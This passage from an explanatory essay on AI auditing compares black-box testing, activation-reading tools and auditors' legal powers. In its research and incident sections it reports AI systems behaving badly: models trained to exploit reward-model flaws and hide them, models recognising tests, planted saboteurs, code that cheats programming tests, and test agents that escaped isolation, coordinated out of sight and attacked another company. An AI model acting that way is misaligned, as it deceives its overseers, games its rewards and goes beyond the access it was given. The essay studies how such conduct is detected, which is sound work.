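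Queries can show that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues think the model's internals could provide the missing evidence. Their example is a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could ask it hundreds of questions, first as a conservative and then as a liberal, and still miss the one question where the answers differ. With white-box access, she could instead train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If no classifier could guess them, the chatbot probably wouldn't have the information it needs to tailor its answers.

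The test is much less useful when the classifier succeeds. For example, the lender's language model reads bank statements and reports missed payments. The statements show customers' names, so a classifier could probably guess their ethnic groups from the model's activations. That wouldn't show that the model makes more mistakes about one group. To find out whether it does, the auditor could change the names and compare the reports, which requires only black-box access.

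Cen and Alur defend black-box testing partly because its results show how the system actually behaves. They leave open when an audit needs more.

Besides activations, Casper and colleagues want auditors to have fine-tuning access, training data and design documents. An auditor who can fine-tune a model may find that harmful abilities the developer suppressed come back easily. Training data and design documents can help her trace a fault to a particular decision. Casper and colleagues consider such access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit, and in 2024 they admitted that methods for interpreting internals were still imperfect. They had good reasons to expect that access to internals would help auditors, but little direct evidence that it did.

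### Four teams look for a planted objective

Measuring whether a method helps auditors requires knowing what they should find, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planted the fault itself. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the exercise as a practice *alignment audit*, an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours.

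The planted objective was to earn high scores from reward models, which are AI systems that rate a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that the flaws were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the high scores they supposedly earn, so the researchers could be confident that the model was pursuing high scores.

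Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data. To win, a team had to attribute the odd behaviour to flaws in reward models and list those flaws.

The three teams that had training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had none, failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few documents that described the flaws.

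The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The winning team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of these features led the team to the documents about reward models.

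Anthropic was impressed at first, but then found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked equally well. The sparse autoencoder did better on another task, such as explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the recipe turns up other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about flawed reward models, and by switching these on and off, the researchers confirmed that the features made the model add the chocolate.

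The exercise involved one model and four teams, and a real fault may not have a handful of documents that explain it. Anthropic concluded that it didn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice. The result supports access to training data more clearly than access to activations.

### Turning activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder offers a fixed list of features, and someone has to work out what each one means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that writes its findings in English. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) works alongside the model under audit:

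1. The model processes some text. The researchers record its activation at one token (a word or part of a word) and one layer of the network.
2. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. A third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training adjusts both. The reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately, and the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

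The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here h is the original activation, z is a description that the verbaliser AV writes for it, and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The double bars measure the distance between the two, and the loss is the average squared distance. To judge how good a given loss is, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

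$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation is (0, 0). The squared distance between them is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the reconstructor produces (0.4, 0.4), its squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, so the description explains 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, of the variance.

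Both new models start as copies of the model under audit. When the researchers trained them directly from that starting point, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained the pair on another Claude model's summaries of the text. After this preliminary stage, the pair usually explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the full training raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in theory develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

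The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the description to one about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half of the attempts, the model's line changed as intended, usually to end in "mouse" or "house".

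### Interpretability in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, three months before the paper on NLAs, and describes how researchers used the tool before the model's release. (The card calls it an "activation oracle".)

In one case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user who mentioned drinking vodka got a reply in Russian. The tool's descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched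 the training data and found such examples. A black-box test would have revealed the Russian replies but given little indication of where to look for the cause.

Another case shows that auditors can misread a model's internals if they stop investigating too early. Researchers gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491, and features associated with deception were active, which suggested a deliberate lie. The researchers then traced which features had influenced the answer and found a more innocent explanation: the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. The deception features became active only after it had given the answer, possibly in response to the discrepancy.

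The strongest argument for looking inside such models may be that they can often detect tests. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

Models don't always say when they think they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the NLA's descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in ten of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in words. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also met it, and both were about designing tests. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look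 more realistic, the share of transcripts that met the criterion fell or stayed the same.

The measure is rough, however. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found fewer transcripts in which the model recognised the test than a count based on the model's own words, because 50 tokens can easily miss the relevant sentence. It is better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one.

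Anthropic also weakened the model's internal representation of being tested and repeated its behavioural audits. In one version of the experiment, the model became moderately more willing to help with misuse. This may mean that it would behave somewhat worse in real use than the tests suggested. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the experiment removed a useful ability. Auditors can't tell which interpretation is right from the internals alone.

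All these findings come from Anthropic's audits of its own models. The researchers have released NLAs for several open-weight models, but outsiders can't use the tool on Opus 4.6 unless Anthropic lets them.

### The chocolate-loving model again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 game, replacing the human teams with an AI agent and varying its tools. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without any training data, which the human team in that condition had failed to do. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that connected the chocolate to known flaws in reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

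The NLA also raised success rates for agents that had all the training data. It did not help agents that had only the part containing the telltale documents, because searching that part was already very effective. The NLA mainly helped agents explain the odd behaviours they had found, and did not help them find many more.

This is the best result so far for the idea that activations can replace missing training data, but the researchers knew from earlier work on this model which layer represented flawed reward models, and they trained the NLA on that layer. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models.

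### When the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might wrongly claim that the passage mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

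An auditor can check claims about the passage by reading it, but she needs the tool for claims about what the model was planning or suspected, which she usually can't check.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description identifies the activation but may still describe it wrongly, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results fits this argument. Deleting false claims from descriptions reduced the reconstructor's accuracy more when the claims were related to the passage than when they were irrelevant. A false mention of a king can apparently help the reconstructor by indicating the right dynasty. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*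 (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time rather than scoring the whole description.

Researchers have started to reduce the errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbaliser to narrow the range of activations that fit its description instead of aiming at a single one, which curbed the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used another AI model to check the descriptions and reward true claims. Adding this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but when it was used throughout, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague.

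Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether better reconstruction makes an NLA more useful to auditors. At first it did, on every test they ran. With longer training, the NLA kept improving at reconstruction but got worse at some of the tests, such as revealing how a model had solved a maths problem. A developer that reported only the variance explained could therefore present a less useful tool as a better one.

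In their tests, a small model, Qwen3-8B, guessed the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the NLA had revealed something the model couldn't readily report. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better just by reading the essay. An auditor who can use a stronger model to read the same text may not need the weaker model's activations.

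*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies the tool to the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training. The extra training taught each test model to conceal a secret word, and the researchers recovered the word for most of the models. This method could help an auditor find out what a developer changed between two versions of a model.

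NLAs have been less helpful for counterfactual questions. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Using NLAs or several other tools that read activations worked no better than reading the transcript. An auditor who wants to know whether a different postcode would have changed a decision would do better to run the model again with that postcode.

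The computation NLAs require also limits their use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The auditor therefore has to decide where to look, which was part of her problem with queries.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The auditing game used a single model, so its results might not apply to others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on documents about it and two on conversations that demonstrated it. Within each pair, they trained one model more strongly than the other not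 to confess.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering, a white-box tool | 22.3% |

The best tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under audit then continued. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

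The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which describe activations in words as NLAs do. (NLAs themselves came out too late for the comparison.) Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
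| From documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Weaker | About zero |
| From conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

An auditor wouldn't know which row applied to the model she was auditing. If the model had learned to hide something well, the bottom row might be the closest match, but even the black-box tools barely helped there, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

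Looking inside the model helped much more in some cases than on average. One example was a model that expressed scepticism towards AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws, one of several with this behaviour. In 16 attempts with each tool, the agent succeeded once with chat alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

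### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Some tools revealed good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, the agent never tried it.

A tool can also mislead the agent. Honesty steering changes a model's activations to make its answers more honest, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent then investigated those faults instead of continuing with questions that might have worked.

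Finally, auditors still have to interpret the evidence correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a very good clue. But the auditing agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

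Supporters of white-box access can reply that these are failures of the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model and expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The gap also affects black-box evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used behavioural tests in a blind audit of five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. A human researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 of them.

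A better investigator would probably get more out of white-box tools, then, but also more out of the black-box tools that are already ahead.

Later work on bias suggests that the benefit of looking inside the model depends on the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to give biased answers to medical questions. Some recommended lower doses for Asian patients, some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and others chose more aggressive treatment for the young. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, which was the easiest bias to detect. Honesty steering made the auditor less successful at finding the age bias, which was the hardest.

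The auditor did best without white-box tools on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Examining a model's internals should help most when the reasoning omits the bias, as it can in hiring, but these results don't show that doing so reliably reveals the bias in those cases.

Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers plant a fault affects how visible it is inside the model. Among the models with racial bias, the activations contained more information about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are generally easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because the extra training changes a small and readable part of the model. If they are right, even the modest gains in AuditBench may overstate how much auditors would gain with faults that nobody planted. The Russian replies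 are better evidence because nobody had planted that fault, and the researchers could confirm their explanation by finding the faulty examples in the training data.

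## The view that auditors' powers matter more than explanations

Anthropic's researchers found the cause of the Russian replies because they could search the training data, and their employer could act on what they found. Most outside auditors can't search a company's data or make the company change anything. Some researchers think audits fail mainly for this reason. They think an auditor needs independence from the company, a right to see the system, a clear standard to judge it by, and consequences for companies that fail, none of which better explanations provide.

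Suppose the lender with the four scores hires an auditor, gives her a perfectly faithful explanation of every refusal, and asks her to check only whether the scores predict repayment. She notices that postcodes count heavily against one ethnic group, but this is outside the scope of her contract, which also lets the lender keep her report private. The lender can carry on as before even though she understands the model completely.

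### Lessons from older kinds of audit

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for lessons in 13 existing audit systems, including those for company accounts, nursing homes and children's products. They compared how each system chooses whom and what to audit, how independent the auditors are, what they may see, what training and standards apply to them, and what happens after they report.

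They call any ostensibly independent auditor "third-party", even one the audited company pays. If the company also decides what the auditor examines, and the audit has few consequences, they think it may be no different in practice from a first-party audit.

The evidence about payment is the strongest. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them instead of the firms they audited. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails their car, so stations have a reason to be lenient. Familiarity matters too. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Requiring companies to change auditors might help, but the evidence is mixed, since a new auditor has to learn how the company works.

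All 13 systems give auditors some access to confidential information. Outside researchers studying AI systems have often faced legal threats instead. Researchers at New York University studying how Facebook delivers adverts, for instance, received a cease-and-desist order. Raji and colleagues consider this lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse, because an auditor can test a model through a controlled interface without taking a copy.

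Auditors who have access and independence can still disagree. In one study, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent.

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, like the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The proposed board could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The case for it depends on evidence from other industries, where auditors often have a definite limit to check, such as a maximum level of exhaust emissions, while AI auditors seldom do.

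### What auditors said they lacked

*Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people in the field at 189 organisations and draws on 152 survey responses and ten interviews. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and 43 of those answered a question about what they needed but didn't have.

| What auditors lacked | Share of auditors |
| --- | --- |
| A commitment to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
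| Power to require changes before a system's launch | 53% |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
| Access to reports of harm after launch | 42% |
| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Access to the system's technical inputs | 35% |

More auditors lacked the power to get faults fixed than lacked access to the system. Eighty percent had recommended changes that the organisation never made.

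Auditors' access depended on whom they worked for. None of the first-party auditors, who were the least independent, reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. Several interviewees said that companies avoid audits because knowing about a fault could make them legally liable for it.

Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results, although 82% of respondents favoured publishing at least some of this material.

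These figures come from a small group, mostly in the United States and Europe, surveyed before most of today's AI laws existed. Auditors also have an interest in asking for more power. None of the ten needs in the published results concerns explanations, so the survey can't show that auditors would have ranked explanations lower.

### Audits that lend false assurance

An audit without these powers can do harm if people believe it. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu describe *audit-washing*, in which an organisation claims credit for an audit that did not properly check its conduct. Google, for example, once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though several courts had ruled against its services during the period assessed. Some of those rulings suggested that Google had violated federal wiretapping law.

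An independent auditor can't always get a company to act on its findings. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit of its policies, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, published in 2020, described some of Facebook's decisions to leave up posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. The auditors had understood the problem and described it in public, but nothing obliged Facebook to act.

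Goodman and Trehu also doubt that explainability can hold companies to account. They think audits can partly replace it, because auditors can investigate a system themselves instead of relying on its developer to explain it. They wrote in 2022, before the recent tools for reading activations, but those tools wouldn't have given Murphy's team any power over Facebook.

### A standard that five DNA audits could meet

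Having a standard helps only if the standard demands enough. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined one for probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA from several people mixed together. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect did not contribute})}$$

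A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample as if it isn't. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio a lot.

The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020 and covers the tests that a laboratory must carry out before it uses the software in criminal cases. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. The tests should establish the kinds of sample on which the software works reliably. In at least two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory's own tests supported.

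Jin and colleagues found five public audit reports, all on a program called STRmix. According to its creators, police and prosecutors had used STRmix in over 690,000 cases worldwide by March 2025. The researchers listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, and compared the list with the reports. On those readings, all five audits could count as compliant. The researchers then compared the audits with what the standard was meant to achieve.

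| Aim of the standard | What the wording requires | What the audits did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the software as analysts use it | "Include evaluating" the analyst's inputs | Two audits gave the software the true number of contributors in their main tests |
| Judge results against a level set in advance | "Address" accuracy and three related measures | Described results as "high" or "as expected" without defining either |
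| Test enough samples | Perform "sufficient" studies | One audit used 17 five-person mixtures and another used 40, and neither justified the number |
| Limit use to samples on which the software works | No explicit requirement | None set such a limit |

The first gap can conceal serious errors. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of the software's false negatives occurred in such cases. An audit that supplies the true number can't detect this problem. The New York report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory never tested this.

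The second gap makes it almost impossible for the software to fail a test. Maryland's laboratory found false-negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". If the laboratory had decided beforehand to accept at most 5%, it would have had to restrict the software's use or justify the higher rate.

Some laboratories instead report likelihood ratios within a set range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This removes weak results but doesn't protect an innocent person for whom the software wrongly produces a ratio of 50,000.

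The study has limits. Only the Maryland report claimed to follow ASB 018, three of the others predated it, and an official assessor might read the requirements more strictly. Jin and colleagues also estimate that about 100 such reports exist, most unpublished. But if audits could comply apparently without using the standard, it probably demanded little that laboratories weren't already doing. A court has nonetheless treated compliance with this and other standards as a reason to admit a program's results.

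These laboratories could run the software as often as they liked, so more access wouldn't have solved the problem. A better explanation of how STRmix calculates a ratio wouldn't have solved it either, because someone still had to decide how many errors were too many. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task and require intermediate steps, such as first writing down what performance is acceptable. They also want defence lawyers to help write the standards, since laboratories have reasons to prefer flexible wording.

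### Six days at OpenAI

Audits of the most advanced AI systems have even less to guide them, and the company can set many of the terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

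- **Time.** Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice.
- **Questions.** Both sides agreed on seven, such as what the agents did and whether they hid it. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope.
- **Dates.** OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
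- **Access.** The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

The investigation still found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts only after the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, which suggests it wanted the work to succeed.

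Even an unpaid auditor has reason to worry about whether a company will invite it back. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR says it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

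### What Illinois will require from 2028

California already had a law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, but it didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law, SB 53, has a very narrow definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, but the agents were taking part in an evaluation.

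California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Developers will also have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and the audits begin a year later, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

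The law gives auditors two things that METR lacked: annual audits whether or not the developer wants them, and, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, rules on auditors' access and reporting. But the developer still hires the auditor, so these would usually be called second-party audits, and the research on payment suggests that this arrangement could make auditors lenient.

The auditor will also check compliance with a law that lets each developer write its own safety framework. A company that promises only to "consider" a risk in its framework could pass the audit as easily as the DNA laboratories met their standard. The Illinois law may also define incidents as narrowly as California's does, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows California's definitions.

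Auditors have no agreed standard to use instead, only proposals such as Brundage and colleagues' levels of assurance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and investors will strongly influence how the industry develops, which gives critics a reason to take part early.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

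Krywko interviewed two critics for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, expects evaluators who work alongside employees to adopt the company's outlook, and thinks commercial and political interests will decide what is redacted. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objects to any right to redact. He wants audit teams to include an expert for every role in the development team. Such teams would be expensive, and few people have the necessary skills.

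### Why powerful auditors still need to understand the system

Chiodo also told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none, which counts against relying on powers alone. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. The staff who built a system could presumably tell an auditor how it works and which documents matter.

The Hugging Face investigators had far more documents than they could read, including many transcripts that were millions of tokens long, so they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data when making a chart. Another described a deceptive attempt to get malicious code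 into Hugging Face's files but didn't make clear that it was malicious. METR couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Having more transcripts made the investigation more complete but harder for people to check.

An auditor also needs to understand a system to order the right changes. Suppose a regulator lets her order the lender to close the gap between its 60% and 90% approval rates. If she doesn't know that the postcode causes the gap, she may order the lender to change how it treats income, which would leave the real cause in place.

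Defenders of stronger powers can reply that an auditor with access can produce her own explanations, but the company's explanation alone doesn't let her force the company to hand over anything else. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps by training small neural networks to do an auditor's job. They varied the networks' access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their size, which stood for computing power.

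| Audit task | What helped most |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | More queries and computing power |
| Detect whether a developer had manipulated a model's responses | Access to internals, especially the early layers |
| Detect lies by language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and computing power |

When the auditing networks were tested on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, more computing power helped, but more access didn't always. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built, and all the auditing networks learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. Still, the results suggest that regulators should decide what an auditor needs to find out before deciding what she may see. An auditor who is comparing a lender's approval rates might reasonably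 give up access to the model's internals in exchange for more test cases, but one who suspects the lender of tampering with its answers should refuse that trade.

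## What auditors need, and which explanations supply it

An accurate explanation can still be useless to an auditor if it doesn't address her question. People who disagree about explanations often have different audits in mind. A regulator comparing approval rates needs different evidence from a lawyer contesting one refusal, and Anthropic's teams needed a third kind to find an objective planted in a model.

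### What practitioners report

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI and asked practitioners which ones they used. They held 27 interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. Most interviews were in North America, and five were in Europe.

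The researchers sorted the tools by seven stages of an audit. They found many for evaluating a system and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or campaigning for changes afterwards. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own. They also struggled to get good, uncompromised data and to apply consistent methods.

SHAP and LIME are mainly evaluation tools, so improving them would help the stage that already has the most tools. However, the interviewees came largely from the researchers' own networks, and the collection of tools ends in September 2023.

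*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a newer tool that helps auditors discover harms. In the study, 71 auditors tried to make a generative AI system misbehave, with and without AI agents to help them. The agents raised the average success rate of the auditors' attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. Their suggestions introduced auditors to new kinds of attack but sometimes narrowed what an auditor tried next.

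Internal auditors may have to produce explanations themselves. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues advise adding an explanation method if the system has none and nobody else in the organisation has examined it. They expect most internal auditors to need outside experts for this, because programming isn't their core skill. This is guidance from consultants at Protiviti, not a survey of what internal auditors want.

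Their example is a credit model that classified 148 of 200 loans correctly. In LIME's explanation of one predicted default, the main reasons were a low current-account balance and the applicant's youth. An auditor could usefully follow up the second reason by asking whether the lender treats young applicants worse and whether the law allows it, but she would need other evidence to answer. Damen and colleagues warn that different methods can give different explanations of the same model.

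### Nine legal experts and a refused loan

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR to act as a bank's internal legal adviser and judge the explanations the bank would send to customers it had refused. The researchers invited about thirty experts, received nine completed questionnaires, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

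Every expert saw *global SHAP*, a chart of how much each input matters to the model on average, and two of three methods that explain a single decision. The three were ordinary SHAP; DiCE, which lists several counterfactuals; and LORE, which gives one if-then rule for the refusal and another that would have led to approval. The experts judged each method on two refusals, one of a customer who really was a high risk and one of a customer the model had misjudged.

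| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP for one decision | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

The experts generally preferred explanations of individual decisions. One complained that global SHAP didn't help build a case for why a particular person was creditworthy. Several found the charts hard to read and wanted ordinary sentences instead. Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to their answers.

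The experts were divided on DiCE. One thought its counterfactuals seemed "great to make a customer happy", because they tell people how to improve their chances, but couldn't see how they would help assess discrimination. Another objected to counterfactuals that the customer couldn't act on.

Nine people are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and State and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The explanations were also meant for customers. Still, checking that a decision is lawful and fair is a large part of an auditor's job, and none of the four methods clearly gave the experts enough information to do it. The experts asked for information missing from the charts, such as details of the training data.

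### What financial supervisors ask for

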